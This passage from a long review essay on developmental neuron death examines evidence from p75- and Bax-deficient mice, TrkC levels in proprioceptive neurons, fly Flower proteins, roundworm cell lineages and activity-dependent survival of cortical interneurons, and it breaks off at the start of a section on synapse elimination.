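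### Mice without p75 or Bax

If BDNF and NT-4 kill neurons through p75, a ganglion without p75 should lose its surplus neurons more slowly. Deppmann and colleagues found about 40% more neurons than normal in p75-deficient mice at birth and three days later, but a normal number by six months. This fits the simulation, in which the death signal sped up a loss that would have happened anyway.

The timing is harder to reconcile with the model. If elimination normally takes two weeks and is ten times slower without p75, it should take about five months. But sympathetic neurons stop depending on NGF at around four weeks, so a shortage of NGF should not kill them after that. Either the extra neurons died sooner than in the simulation, or something else killed them later. Counting the neurons at four weeks would help decide between these explanations.

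Mice born without p75 are also an imprecise test, because p75 helps TrkA bind NGF. Deleting p75 could therefore weaken the survival signal as well as remove the death signal.

Deppmann and colleagues also examined ganglia from Bax-deficient mice, in which neurons that would normally lose the competition survive. More than half of the neurons were small and had little TrkA. Sensitisation predicts this for neurons that got little NGF, since they would never have received the signal to make more receptors.

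The proportion is plausible too. Kristiansen and Ham cite an experiment that obtained about 2.5 times as many sympathetic neurons from one-day-old Bax-deficient mice as from normal ones. If the ganglia differ by that much, 60% of the neurons in a Bax-deficient ganglion are extras. That is many more than expected if a normal ganglion loses a third of its neurons, since saving them all would increase the final number by only half. Perhaps many neurons normally die before birth, or perhaps neurons without Bax survive extraction better.

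### Later tests of the model

The claim about signal duration has gained some support. Suo, Park and colleagues (2013), in *Coronin-1 is a neurotrophin endosomal effector required for developmental competition for survival*, identified Coronin-1 as a protein that protects the endosomes carrying NGF and TrkA. Without it, these endosomes fuse six to ten times faster with lysosomes, the compartments where a cell breaks down waste. Coronin-1 also lets endosomes that reach the cell body return to the surface and re-enter the cell, so they can keep signalling.

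Coronin-1 was already known from tuberculosis research. Martorella, Barford and colleagues (2016) note in *Emergent Role of Coronin-1a in Neuronal Signaling* that the tuberculosis bacterium uses this protein to avoid destruction in lysosomes. The neuron seems to protect its survival signal in a similar way. Deppmann and Mihalas both worked on the Coronin-1 study, so it is not a fully independent test of their model.

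Better evidence that p75 signaling kills neurons comes from experiments on Ret, a receptor for a different family of trophic factors. Donnelly and Pierchala review their own finding that some sympathetic neurons carry Ret during the period of cell death and soon disappear. Ret attaches to p75 and strengthens its death signal. It also speeds up the breakdown of TrkA, so a neuron already short of NGF becomes even less able to respond to it.

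They then deleted either Ret or p75 from these neurons in living mice during the period of cell death. Each deletion reduced apoptosis and left more neurons in the ganglion. The timing avoids the main problem with mice that have lacked p75 from the beginning. The experiment shows that p75 helps kill neurons during normal development, but it doesn't show where the substances that activate p75 come from.

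The source of the death signal is the weakest part of the model. In the 2008 account, neurons release BDNF and NT-4 inside the ganglion and kill neighbouring cell bodies. Escudero, Cabeza and colleagues (2019), in *c-Jun N-terminal kinase (JNK)-dependent internalization and Rab5-dependent endocytic sorting*, grew sympathetic neurons with their axons in a separate chamber and applied BDNF only to the axons. After 30 hours, many of the cell bodies had died. Endosomes carrying p75 travelled towards the cell body at about 1.5 micrometres per second, at which speed they would cover a centimetre in just under two hours. Blocking the motor protein that pulls them reduced cell death.

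Escudero and colleagues also cite growing evidence that BDNF from the target kills developing sympathetic neurons. If the target supplies both NGF and BDNF, neurons competing for NGF could die when their TrkA signal is weak, even if neighbouring neurons do nothing to kill them. The experiment cannot show how often this happens in an animal, because the researchers had to add potassium chloride to keep the neurons alive without NGF. A cleaner test would remove BDNF and NT-4 from the sympathetic neurons but not from their targets, then count the surviving neurons.

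A neuron may produce part of the death signal itself. *Recent advances in understanding context-dependent mechanisms controlling neurotrophin signaling and function* describes how sympathetic neurons cut more of their p75 into fragments when they lose NGF. A fragment then carries the death signal from the axon to the cell body. Kristiansen and Ham mention evidence that TrkA can trigger death when it has no NGF to bind, although the mechanism was unknown when they wrote. If so, having many receptors helps a neuron when NGF is available but may harm it when NGF runs out.

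Some indirect evidence supports the idea that cell bodies in sensory ganglia signal to one another. In *Control of neurite growth and guidance by an inhibitory cell-body signal*, Bicknell, Pujic and colleagues (2018) grew whole rat ganglia and separated neurons in the same gel. Fibres from whole ganglia reached an average of 817 micrometres at a moderate concentration of NGF but only 491 at a high one. Separated neurons showed no such decline, so something in the intact ganglion was probably holding back growth. Bicknell and colleagues suggested that neighbouring cell bodies might release an inhibitory substance, but thought that support cells in the ganglion might also be responsible. They measured growth rather than survival.

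Li and colleagues still treat the 2008 model as the high point of the theory of competition for trophic factors. They divide the model into self-reinforcement, in which NGF increases the amount of its own receptor, and cross-repression, in which winners help kill losers. The evidence for self-reinforcement is considerably better. Establishing cross-repression requires proof that the death signal in a living ganglion comes from the winning neurons.

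### What the competition selects

The feedback produces differential amplification first and then subset selection. While all the neurons are alive, some gain TrkA and respond more strongly to NGF. Later, the neurons with weak signalling die, leaving a subset of the original neurons. The surviving neurons make more TrkA but do not reproduce, so this is not Darwinian selection.

It is much less clear what distinguishes the winners. Sensitisation begins when an axon reaches its target, so a neuron might win because its axon arrived early. It might also win because its axon grew into a spot with more NGF, or because it had slightly more TrkA by chance. In the toy example, swapping the starting shares would make the other neuron win. If accidents like these decide the outcome, the competition favours no trait. But if axons arrive early because their neurons have some lasting trait, such as faster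 growth, the same feedback would select for that trait.

Examining the small neurons in Bax-deficient mice does not settle the question, just as examining rescued motor neurons did not. Sensitisation makes the problem worse, because the better the feedback works, the less one can infer about the initial difference between two neurons from their final difference.

Li and colleagues define a cell's fitness as its ability to outcompete its neighbours, so the claim that fitter neurons survive is true by definition. To find out whether the competition favours a trait, researchers have to measure that trait before the neurons begin to die and then see whether it predicts which ones survive.

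## Sensory neurons whose odds differ before the competition

Proprioceptive neurons sense how far a muscle has stretched. Their cell bodies sit in the ganglia beside the spinal cord. They depend on NT-3, which they detect with the receptor TrkC. In mice, about half of the proprioceptive neurons at forelimb level die between days 12 and 12.5 of development. The usual version of the neurotrophic hypothesis assumes that they all start with the same chance of survival. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested that assumption in *A cell fitness selection model for neuronal survival during development* (2019) by measuring one trait of the neurons before the deaths began.

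The trait was the amount of TrkC, which on day 11.5 varied widely from neuron to neuron, with no obvious link to cell size or position in the ganglion. Early-born neurons were as likely to have low levels as high ones, so having more time to accumulate TrkC did not explain the higher levels.

In sympathetic neurons, NGF increases production of its own receptor, so a high receptor level may be a result of winning the competition. Differences in TrkC levels among sensory neurons, however, seem to arise independently of the target. Wang and colleagues kept mouse ganglia in culture for six hours with or without NT-3 and found no difference in the activity of the TrkC gene, although another gene known to respond to NT-3 became 4.4 times as active. TrkC levels were also normal in embryos without NT-3, whose neurons survived because they also lacked Bax. In earlier work on chicks, removing the limb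 did not change TrkC levels before the death period.

### Following the neurons through the death period

Wang and colleagues first lowered TrkC in chick embryos by giving them short RNA molecules that reduce its production, along with a green fluorescent label. Only about 7% of the proprioceptive neurons took these up, so nearly all their neighbours were normal. On day 5, before the death period, the treated neurons were still present in roughly the expected number. By day 7 there were 80% fewer of them than in embryos given an inactive RNA.

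They then looked at mice without Bax, which had about 2.2 times as many proprioceptive neurons as normal mice on day 13.5. Neurons with low TrkC made up an unusually large share of these, and many of them had shrunk. Just as small neurons in a Bax-deficient sympathetic ganglion might be small because they lost the competition, these neurons could have low TrkC because they lost it. That is less likely, though, because going without NT-3 does not seem to lower TrkC.

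Neither experiment shows that natural differences in TrkC matter in a normal mouse. To test this, the researchers used mice in which cells that make TrkC also make an enzyme that can switch on a permanent red label. The enzyme works only when a drug is present. At a low dose of the drug, cells with more enzyme are more likely to be labelled, and three-quarters of the labelled neurons had above-average TrkC. Labelled neurons rose from 11.6% of the population before the death period to 20.9% after it. The proportion did not rise when the researchers labelled neurons regardless of TrkC level. It also stayed level, at 13.2% and then 13.5%, when they used the first method after the death period had ended.

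These figures allow a rough estimate of the odds of survival. Suppose a ganglion starts with 1,000 proprioceptive neurons, of which 116 have the label. If blocking death gives 2.2 times as many neurons, about 455 normally survive, and 20.9% of those, or 95, have the label. So about 82% of the labelled neurons survive (95 of 116), compared with 41% of the others (360 of 884). The gap between neurons with high and low TrkC is probably wider, since a quarter of the labelled neurons had below-average levels and many unlabelled ones had high levels. A neuron's TrkC level clearly changes its odds but doesn't determine whether it survives.

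### Retinoic acid and RUNX3

The proposed cause of these differences is RUNX3, a transcription factor (a protein that controls how active other genes are). Neurons with more RUNX3 had more TrkC. Mice without the *Runx3* gene still formed the usual number of TrkC neurons, but these neurons had TrkC levels like those at the low end of the normal range.

RUNX3 responds in turn to retinoic acid, a signalling molecule derived from vitamin A. Tissue around the young ganglia makes retinoic acid shortly before RUNX3 appears. When Wang and colleagues added retinoic acid to ganglia from chick embryos too young to have RUNX3, the protein appeared within 12 hours. Higher doses produced more RUNX3 in each cell, whereas NT-3 produced none. In mice lacking an enzyme that makes retinoic acid, 29% of the TrkC neurons did not make RUNX3. These mice had a normal number of TrkC neurons at first, but after the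 death period they had about half the usual number of proprioceptive neurons.

It is still unclear why neighbouring neurons end up with different amounts of RUNX3. Wang and colleagues assume that retinoic acid surrounds the ganglion evenly, and suggest that chance may expose some neurons to more of it. If so, survival still depends partly on chance, but at a stage before the competition. Their description of the differences as "genetically encoded" could mislead, because the neurons in a ganglion have essentially the same genes and differ in how active those genes are.

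Maturity may also be part of the explanation. When the researchers measured gene activity in individual cells on day 11.5, the proprioceptive neurons fell into a high-RUNX3 and a low-RUNX3 group. Genes for synaptic signalling, mature electrical impulses and detecting mechanical force were more active in the high group. An estimate of how each cell's gene activity was changing suggested that low-RUNX3 neurons were turning into high-RUNX3 ones. The low group may therefore be neurons that mature later, some of which catch up before the deaths begin. Labelling and tracking low-RUNX3 neurons would show how many do.

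### What fitness means here

Wang and colleagues call neurons fitter if features they have before the death period make them more likely to survive it. This avoids the circularity of Li and colleagues' definition. Wang and colleagues also argue that the fitter neurons are functionally more mature, in which case the deaths would improve the population's quality as well as reduce its size. The gene activity supports this, but they did not test whether the survivors work better.

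The samples were small. Many comparisons used two to four animals, and the main labelling result comes from six embryos before the death period and five after it. That result also covers only one type of sensory neuron. Replicating it in another type, with more animals, would make the general claim much more convincing.

Having more receptors also helps a neuron compete for NT-3, so the result corrects the neurotrophic hypothesis rather than replacing it. Neurons with high TrkC still need NT-3. *A Chemoattractant Role for NT-3 in Proprioceptive Axon Guidance* reports that 15-day mouse embryos lacking NT-3 had no TrkC neurons in these ganglia, but that embryos lacking both NT-3 and Bax did.

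Survival also depends on more than how a neuron compares with its neighbours. In mice without *Runx3*, all the proprioceptive neurons die, whereas comparison alone should spare about half of them even if every neuron had low TrkC. In culture, these neurons did not respond to a low dose of NT-3, but a dose 50 times as high saved some of them. Neurons may need a minimum level of TrkC to benefit from the normal supply of NT-3. However, RUNX3 also affects other genes, so low TrkC may not be the whole reason the neurons die.

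Like TrkA without NGF, TrkC might be harmful where NT-3 is scarce. *NTRK3 Is a Potential Tumor Suppressor Gene Commonly Inactivated by Epigenetic Mechanisms* describes adding the TrkC gene, *NTRK3*, to colorectal cancer cells that lacked it. Caspase activity rose two- to threefold, and adding NT-3 suppressed the resulting apoptosis. *Epigenetic Regulation of Trk Receptors and Neurotrophic Signalling in Neuroblastoma* describes a similar switch in a childhood nerve tumour when trophic support falls. Both results come from tumours, so they may not apply to healthy developing neurons.

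The timing is further evidence against the idea that the target sets the number of neurons. Proprioceptive axons do not reach their muscles until about day 14, well after the neuron deaths. The NT-3 that keeps the neurons alive comes from limb tissue that the axons grow through on the way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the surviving neurons determine how many sense organs the muscles get, which reverses the usual direction of matching.

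### Flower and azot in fruit flies

Fruit flies have a system that compares neighbouring cells more directly. Their cells display a membrane protein called Flower, which comes in three forms. Two of these, the Lose forms, can mark a cell for removal, although *Cell competition from development to neurodegeneration* notes that only LoseB is needed to remove neurons. According to Merino, Rhiner and colleagues (2015) in *Elimination of Unfit Cells Maintains Tissue Health and Prolongs Lifespan*, a marked cell is safe if its neighbours have similar levels of the mark, and a secreted protein called Sparc can protect it even if they do not.

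In the developing fly eye, this system removes surplus neurons from incomplete ommatidia, the repeated units that make up the eye. *“Fitness Fingerprints” Mediate Physiological Culling of Unwanted Neurons in Drosophila* (2013) reports that Flower is necessary and sufficient for this removal. Merino and colleagues later identified a gene, *azot*, that links the mark to cell death. LoseB appears in light-sensing neurons at the edge of the eye 36–38 hours after the pupa forms, and *azot* is active there by 40 hours. Deleting *azot* greatly reduced the number of dying cells. Several other kinds of apoptosis continued normally without it, so *azot* is not part of the machinery that every dying cell uses.

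An experiment in the developing wing shows that this kind of fitness is relative. Healthy, normal cells die when they grow beside cells that make extra Myc, a protein that promotes growth. Without *azot*, 100 times as many patches of these normal cells survived.

A neuron's fitness in the eye also seems to depend on where it is, because a signalling protein called Wingless switches on LoseB in neurons at the edge. The system removes unwanted neurons there, but there is little reason to think that the same neurons would have done badly in the middle.

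Marked cells do not always die, and *azot* is not always necessary for their deaths. Marques-Reis (2024), in *Azot is Not Essential for Loser Cell Elimination in a Time-dependent Manner*, counted marked cells in the visual centres of adult fly brains over 28 days. In flies without *azot*, the number of LoseB cells rose to 1.4 times its starting level by day 14, then fell to 0.6 times that level by day 21. Many marked cells were dying around day 14, so something other than *azot* can trigger their deaths. In flies with a working copy of *azot*, an average of 34–50% of LoseB cells were active in the *azot* pathway and dying at any one time, though some of the others may have died later. The proportion was higher after a brain injury. *Brain Regeneration in Drosophila Involves Comparison of Neuronal Fitness* reports signs of death in 64% of LoseB cells three days after the damage.

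### Progenitors that eliminate their siblings

Competition can begin before there are any neurons. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that sibling cells "potentially" eliminate 24–30% of the progenitors in the mouse forebrain. The qualifier is sensible, because a progenitor that disappears beside a thriving sibling may have died from an unrelated cause. To find out whether this competition occurs naturally, researchers gave progenitors different fluorescent colours and tracked their descendants. The Chinese Academy of Sciences says that they collected more than 1,000 labelled mouse brains.

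Genetic experiments provide stronger evidence that progenitors can compete. Progenitors that lack the gene *Axin2* survive normally if all of them lack it, but if only some do, those cells die by apoptosis and their neighbours may engulf them. Progenitors without p53, a protein that helps trigger these deaths, multiply and cause less fit neighbours to die, but only if the neighbours still have p53. Losing *Axin2* is therefore a handicap only relative to other cells, whereas losing *Runx3* kills proprioceptive neurons even when all of them lack it.

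The cells that win this competition are not necessarily the best ones for the animal. A progenitor gains an advantage by losing p53, which normally helps prevent cancer. Li and colleagues report that disabling several genes that drive the competition produces more neurons and a larger brain, so the competition may help limit brain size. It may also preserve the supply of stem cells. *Compromised cell competition exhausts neural stem cells pool* links weaker competition in mice to a later shortage of neural stem cells, although the evidence is correlational.

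A progenitor without p53 passes the defect to its daughters when it divides, so the winning trait spreads by copying. This meets Maynard Smith's three conditions for Darwinian selection, at least when an experimenter has supplied the genetic difference. Without that intervention, sibling progenitors have nearly identical genes, so their competition meets the conditions only if daughters inherit the differences in gene activity that make one sibling stronger than another.

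### Deaths without a contest in a roundworm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* loses many cells with hardly any competition. Biologists have traced the ancestry of every cell in the worm, and *The Embryonic Cell Lineage of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* describes the cells' fates as highly invariant. A hermaphrodite, the worm's self-fertilising sex, generates 1,090 cells, not counting those that make eggs and sperm, and the same 131 die in every animal. Of these, 105 belong to branches of the family tree that produce only neurons and their support cells. *A High-Throughput Small Molecule Screen for C. elegans Linker Cell Death Inhibitors* reports that most of the deaths happen within 30 minutes of the division that produced the cell. Most of the dying cells have not yet specialised, so they have no axon with which to compete for a target.

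Some cell deaths depend on a signal as well as on ancestry. *LIN-3/EGF Promotes the Programmed Cell Death of Specific Cells in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports that when a growth-factor signal was defective, about 10% of certain doomed cells in the worm's throat survived. The other 18 doomed cells in that region died almost as usual.

The cells that normally die may still be able to function as neurons. Kochersberger, Torkashvand and colleagues (2023), in *Programmed Cell Death Modifies Neural Circuits and Tunes Intrinsic Behavior*, studied worms that lack the main caspase responsible for these deaths. They focused on the two RIM neurons, which help control when a crawling worm reverses. Each RIM neuron has a sister that normally dies. In the mutants, the sisters survived, received synapses from the RIM neurons' usual partner and became active at the start of each reversal, as normal RIM neurons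 do.

The extra neurons also changed how the worms moved. Mutants began about 60% fewer reversals than normal worms, and their reversals lasted 3.8 seconds instead of 2.45. The mutants had many other surplus cells, so Kochersberger and colleagues compared mutants with four RIM-like neurons to mutants in which the two sisters had died as usual. Mutants with all four neurons averaged 2.9 reversals, mutants without the sisters averaged 4.1, and normal worms in the same experiment averaged 5.4. The sisters can clearly work as neurons, even though the worm normally kills them. Kochersberger and colleagues suggest that evolution could adjust a worm's behaviour by changing which cells die, in which case selection would be among worms and not among their neurons.

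## Cortical neurons whose survival depends on activity

Interneurons in the mouse cortex seem to die on an internal schedule, like the cells that die during roundworm development. These interneurons form deep in the embryo's forebrain and migrate a long way to the cortex. Under the neurotrophic hypothesis, too many would arrive, and they would compete for a trophic factor from the cortex. Southwell, Paredes and colleagues (2012) tested this idea in *Intrinsically determined cell death of developing cortical interneurons* and found little support for it.

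"Intrinsically determined cell death of developing cortical interneurons" (2012) estimated that 40% of these cells die after birth in mice, by apoptosis that requires Bax. Among young interneurons transplanted into the cortex of other mice or grown in a dish, cell death occurred at about the age when interneurons normally die. When they die therefore seems to depend on their age rather than on a signal sent by the surrounding cortex at a particular time.

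Southwell and colleagues varied the size of their interneuron grafts 200-fold, and the same fraction of cells died throughout. This is hard to explain if the cells compete for a fixed supply. If the cortex could support only 5,000 extra interneurons, a graft of 6,000 would lose a sixth of its cells, while one 200 times larger would lose more than 99%.

Southwell and colleagues also transplanted interneurons without TrkB, the receptor for BDNF. If interneurons competed for BDNF, cells that could not detect it should have lost, but they survived as well as normal ones. This is strong evidence against competition for BDNF, but the researchers left open the possibility that interneurons compete for a signal that other interneurons produce. A larger graft would then produce more of that signal, much as a doubly innervated frog's leg might make more trophic factor.

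### Pyramidal cells keep interneurons alive

The interneurons' own schedule cannot fully explain their deaths, because changing the pyramidal cells around them changes how many survive. In *Pyramidal cell regulation of interneuron survival sculpts cortical networks*, Wong, Bercsenyi and colleagues (2018) first used permanent fluorescent labels to count both kinds of cell in mice. The number of pyramidal cells fell by about 12% between days 2 and 5 after birth, then held steady. The number of interneurons held steady until day 5, then fell by about 30% by day 10. The interneurons counted came from two embryonic regions and included the two largest classes, parvalbumin cells and somatostatin cells, each named after a substance it makes.

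The number of pyramidal cells stabilized first, so Wong and colleagues suspected that these cells influenced the interneurons. They measured the activity of 171 interneurons in three awake pups on day 7, using a protein that glows in response to calcium, which neurons take in when they fire. When they looked for the same cells on day 8, 18 had disappeared. These had probably died, since interneurons have stopped migrating by then. They had been less active on day 7 than the 153 that remained.

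Activity on day 7 predicted death only weakly. Wong and colleagues reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.65. This means that if you picked one cell that died and one that lived at random, the less active of the two would be the one that died about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some cells may also have been quiet because they were already dying.

As a better test, the researchers changed the activity of pyramidal cells. They used a virus to give the cells an artificial receptor that responds to a particular drug, with one version making cells more active and another making them less active. They gave pups the drug from day 5 to day 8 and counted interneurons on day 21. Making pyramidal cells more active increased the number of interneurons, and making them less active reduced it. The same treatment from day 10 to day 13 had no effect, so activity matters only while interneurons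 are liable to die.

Wong and colleagues also prevented pyramidal cells from dying by deleting *Bax* from them in mice that lacked the related gene *Bak*. These mice had about 12% more pyramidal cells than normal and about 30% more parvalbumin and somatostatin interneurons. Blocking death in the interneurons themselves produced the same increase, which suggests that the extra pyramidal cells saved nearly all the interneurons that can be saved.

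If interneurons had increased in proportion to pyramidal cells, however, their number should have risen by about 12%. Perhaps most doomed interneurons get only slightly less input than they need, so a small increase in input rescues them. The comparison is also weakened because the mice lacked *Bak* in every cell, including the interneurons, while the control mice had it. Losing *Bak* alone probably saves few interneurons, given how much their deaths depend on Bax, but control mice without *Bak* would have ruled out such an effect.

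### PTEN and the survival signal

The pyramidal cells' influence seems to involve PTEN, an enzyme that counteracts Akt, a protein that also helps keep sympathetic neurons alive. Wong and colleagues found that a minority of interneurons had unusually high PTEN at the time when most deaths occur. Making the pyramidal cells more active lowered PTEN in the interneurons. The proposed mechanism is that input from pyramidal cells reduces PTEN, which leaves Akt free to keep the interneuron alive.

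Two experiments support the last step. Deleting the *Pten* gene from interneurons increased their number, although it also increased the density of blood vessels, which might have helped the interneurons survive. A drug that blocks PTEN also increased their number without changing the blood vessels, but only during the period when interneurons normally die. Nobody followed individual cells with high PTEN to see whether they were the ones that died.

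Other interneurons depend on different inputs. In *Serotonergic regulation of bipolar cell survival in the developing cerebral cortex*, Wong, Selten and colleagues (2022) found that activity affected the survival of three further classes. When they stopped pyramidal cells from releasing glutamate, which excites other neurons, two of the classes lost cells, but the third, bipolar cells, did not. Bipolar cells rely on serotonin, which comes from distant parts of the brain, so their numbers may depend partly on neurons outside the cortex.

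Activity also helps cortical neurons survive in a dish. *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex* describes recordings in which neurons were more likely to survive if they fired often, in bursts and in synchrony with nearby neurons. According to *Calcium and activity-dependent signaling in the developing cerebral cortex*, stimulating young cortical neurons with potassium chloride improves their survival by making them produce more neurotrophins, and blocking calcium entry removes the benefit. Activity may therefore help some cortical neurons survive by increasing their supply of trophic factors rather than by replacing the need for them.

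### Interneurons without gamma-protocadherins

Interneurons can have very different chances of survival even when their inputs are similar. Gamma-protocadherins are proteins on a cell's surface that bind to matching proteins on neighbouring cells. Mancia Leon, Spatazza and colleagues (2020) deleted all 22 of them from the cells that produce interneurons in *Clustered gamma-protocadherins regulate cortical interneuron programmed cell death*, and the cortex had about half the usual number of interneurons. The interneurons formed and migrated normally, but more of them died during the usual period of cell death. Deleting *Bax* as well prevented the loss.

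During the period of cell death, interneurons without gamma-protocadherins had normal shapes, were as excitable as normal cells and received similar numbers of excitatory and inhibitory inputs, so weak input probably didn't cause their deaths. Removing just three of the 22 gamma-protocadherins increased cell death. When the researchers removed all 22 from parvalbumin cells after this period, the cells survived.

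Mancia Leon and colleagues then transplanted equal numbers of normal and mutant cells together. Both kinds were about equally common six days later, but 96% of the mutant cells disappeared over the next 15 days. The loss was smaller in mice where nearly all of these interneurons carried the mutation, at about 70% if 40% of interneurons normally die and the mutation halves the number of survivors. Normal cells may therefore have reduced the mutant cells' survival, and Mancia Leon and colleagues concluded that the two kinds compete.

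The death rate of the normal cells complicates that conclusion. About 63% of them died in the mixed grafts, compared with 39% in grafts that contained only normal cells. If the two kinds were competing for a limited supply, the normal cells should have survived better alongside such weak rivals. Mancia Leon and colleagues caution that they would need more animals to confirm the 63% figure. If the figure is right, interneurons may help keep one another alive, so that a cell surrounded by dying neighbours loses some of its support. Survival also didn't depend on the density of the grafted cells, which varied fivefold from place to place, and this too is easier to explain without competition for a local supply.

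### Changing the types of pyramidal cell

Interneurons also depend on which types of pyramidal cell surround them. Some subtypes of interneuron connect mainly to pyramidal cells in one of the cortex's six layers. Wu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Pyramidal neurons proportionately alter the identity and survival of specific cortical interneuron subtypes*, compared regions of the normal mouse cortex. One type of layer 4 pyramidal cell made up 3% of pyramidal cells in a motor region and 27% in a touch region. The somatostatin cells that connect to layer 4 made up 8% of all somatostatin cells in the motor region and 25% in the touch region.

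Wu and colleagues tested whether the pyramidal cells cause this match by using mice without *Fezf2*, a gene that is active in developing pyramidal cells but never in interneurons. These mice lack the pyramidal cells normally found in the lower part of layer 5 and have extra ones of a type found in layer 6. Their interneurons changed too: two subtypes from lower layer 5 fell by about 80%, and several from layer 6 roughly doubled. The mutation cannot affect interneurons directly, so the altered pyramidal cells must have caused these changes.

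The two layer 5 subtypes declined for different reasons, and only the somatostatin cells are a case of selection. When Wu and colleagues deleted *Bax* from the interneurons, the number of layer 5 somatostatin cells doubled, which means that many of them had been dying. The number of layer 5 parvalbumin cells did not recover. Most of these cells had probably turned into the layer 6 subtype, as their gene activity on day 7 suggested, and a cell count alone cannot distinguish this change from death.

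A later version of the work, *Pyramidal neurons proportionately alter cortical interneuron subtypes* (2026), reports that this influence does not require the usual electrical activity at synapses. The researchers silenced the layer 5 pyramidal cells in one experiment and blocked their release of chemicals in another. The results suggested at least two kinds of signal, and a search of gene activity identified secreted factors and adhesion molecules as candidates. Pyramidal cells therefore seem more like a traditional target that supplies trophic factors. This is consistent with the earlier finding that raising or lowering pyramidal activity changes how many interneurons survive, because a neuron may need both activity and a signal from the right partner.

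### Activity dependence and competition

Interneurons whose survival depends on activity are not necessarily competing for it, with the best-connected ones surviving at the expense of the others. An exam that 40 out of 100 people fail shows the difference. If the exam has a fixed pass mark, each person's result depends only on their own score. If there are only 60 places, the candidates are competing, because each person who does better pushes someone else out. Forty people fail in either case, so the number of failures doesn't show whether there was competition.

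An experiment could test for competition by making a few scattered cortical interneurons more active and counting their untreated neighbours. If the neurons compete, more of the neighbours should die. In the 2022 experiments, directly raising the activity of interneurons saved the treated cells, but this would also happen if each neuron only had to reach a fixed level of activity to survive. Li and colleagues conclude that direct evidence of competition for survival is still lacking for both cortical pyramidal cells and interneurons.

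The indirect evidence is mixed. Adding pyramidal cells saved interneurons, just as adding a limb bud saved some motor neurons in the chick, so pyramidal cells seem to provide a limited supply of support. Losing some interneurons can also help others survive. *Modulation of Apoptosis Controls Inhibitory Interneuron Number in the Cortex* (Denaxa, Neves and colleagues, 2018) describes mice without *Lhx6*, a gene that one group of interneurons needs to develop and survive. As that group shrank, fewer cells died in another group that does not use the gene, and the total number of interneurons stayed about the same. Normal interneurons transplanted into these mice also survived better, and the number of survivors was 181% of that in littermates with a working copy of the gene.

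Besides competition, increased cortical activity could explain this rescue. Interneurons quieten the cortex, so it becomes more active when fewer of them work properly, and that activity could keep the remaining interneurons alive. Genes that respond to activity were more active in these mice. The losses and gains also occurred in different layers, with the first group losing the most cells in layer 4 and the second gaining the most in layers 5 and 6. Denaxa and colleagues therefore favoured a signal that acts across the cortex over one that passes between neighbouring cells.

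Each interneuron would still lower the others' chances of survival, because it reduces the activity that they all need. This feedback is enough to regulate their number, as a thermostat regulates temperature, without the surviving cells taking anything from those that die. It might also explain why larger grafts did not have a higher death rate. Southwell and colleagues increased the number of cortical interneurons by up to 35%, but inhibitory signals did not increase in proportion, so the extra cells may have done too little to reduce activity in the cortex.

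### How many pyramidal cells die?

Li and colleagues give an estimate that 25–35% of pyramidal cells die, more than twice the 12% that Wong and colleagues counted in 2018. Timing could explain part of the difference, since the 2018 count began two days after birth and would have missed any earlier deaths. For both figures to be right, 15–26 of every 100 pyramidal cells would have to die before day 2, followed by 12% of those left.

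The mice whose pyramidal cells could not die make such a large early loss less likely. They had only about 12% more pyramidal cells than normal. If 25–35% normally die, preventing all the deaths should have produced 33–54% more. The early loss remains possible if the gene deletion took effect too late to prevent it.

Timing cannot explain every disagreement, however. *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex* reports that 30–40% of both excitatory and inhibitory neurons die between days 4 and 11, a period when Wong and colleagues found that pyramidal numbers had almost stopped changing. *Electrical activity controls area-specific expression of neuronal apoptosis* reports that up to 50% of newly formed cortical neurons die soon after birth. The estimates may vary partly because death rates differ between areas and layers, and a heavily affected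 area can lose far more than the average.

The best estimate of pyramidal cell loss in the weeks after birth seems to be 12%, because that figure comes from counting labelled cells across the whole neocortex at successive ages. Wong and colleagues counted cells because the usual marker of dying cells is visible only briefly and also appears in neurons that are not dying. They had only three to five mice at each age, so the true figure could differ by several percentage points.

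The percentages for interneurons don't quite agree either. If 40% normally die, preventing every death should increase the final number by 67%. But when Wu and colleagues deleted *Bax* from interneurons, the number rose by 36%, which corresponds to a normal loss of about 26%. Either some interneurons can die without Bax, or 40% is too high for the cells the team counted.

### When the extra neurons survive

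Mice that lack Bax in every cell can live to adulthood, but it is hard to tell how the extra neurons affect their behaviour. Deleting *Bax* throughout the body affects every tissue where cells die by apoptosis, so something other than surplus neurons in the cortex might cause a change in behaviour. The roundworm allowed a better test because researchers could trace part of the change in its behaviour to two particular neurons.

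*Activity-dependent death of transient Cajal-Retzius neurons is required for functional cortical wiring* describes the effects of blocking the death of Cajal-Retzius cells in mice. These early neurons help build the cortex and then largely disappear after birth. When some of them survived and remained electrically active, pyramidal cells in the upper layers grew more complex dendrites with more spines, and the balance between excitation and inhibition was upset. Activity usually helps neurons survive, but Cajal-Retzius cells survive better when they are made harder to excite.

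Surplus interneurons may connect less well to other cells. *Developmental cell death regulates lineage-related interneuron-oligodendroglia functional clusters and oligodendrocyte homeostasis* reports that deleting *Bax* from one family of cells left mice with 32–35% more interneurons. The deletion also saved many of the cells that develop into oligodendrocytes, which insulate axons. An interneuron in these mice was less likely to connect to one of these developing cells than in a normal mouse, even though there were more of both.

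Blocking cell death can also reveal which interneurons would normally have died. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, most subtypes made up a similar share of the interneurons with or without *Bax*, so cell death seems to remove about the same proportion of each. But roughly 10% of the interneurons in the mice without *Bax* belonged to two groups that were absent from normal mice. These cells expressed genes typical of interneurons outside the cortex, and Wu and colleagues think they had probably migrated to the wrong place. If so, cell death in the cortex removes misplaced interneurons as well as reducing the total number.

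## Muscle fibres and visual cortex: competition among connections

Motor neurons that survive cell death in the embryo still lose many of their connections after birth. In newborn mammals, axons from several motor neurons meet each muscle fibre at one small patch of its surface, the endplate. Over the next few weeks, all but one of these axons withdraw from each fibre. The neurons survive, but each has a smaller motor unit, the set of muscle fibres it controls.

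In synapse elimination, a developing muscle fibre loses its connections from all but one axon. Van Ooyen (2001), in *Competition in the development of nerve connections*, points out that the name is slightly misleading, because the remaining axon adds contacts while the others lose theirs, and the total area of synapse on the fibre grows. The competition is between branches of axons, so a neuron can keep its connection to one fibre while losing its connection to the next.

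### From several axons to one

Every muscle fibre ends up with exactly one axon, which suggests that axons compete, but Robinson (2012), in *Axons Compete for Neuromuscular Junctions*, lists two other explanations. Branches might withdraw at random, or some feature of the neuron and the muscle might determine in advance which branch stays.

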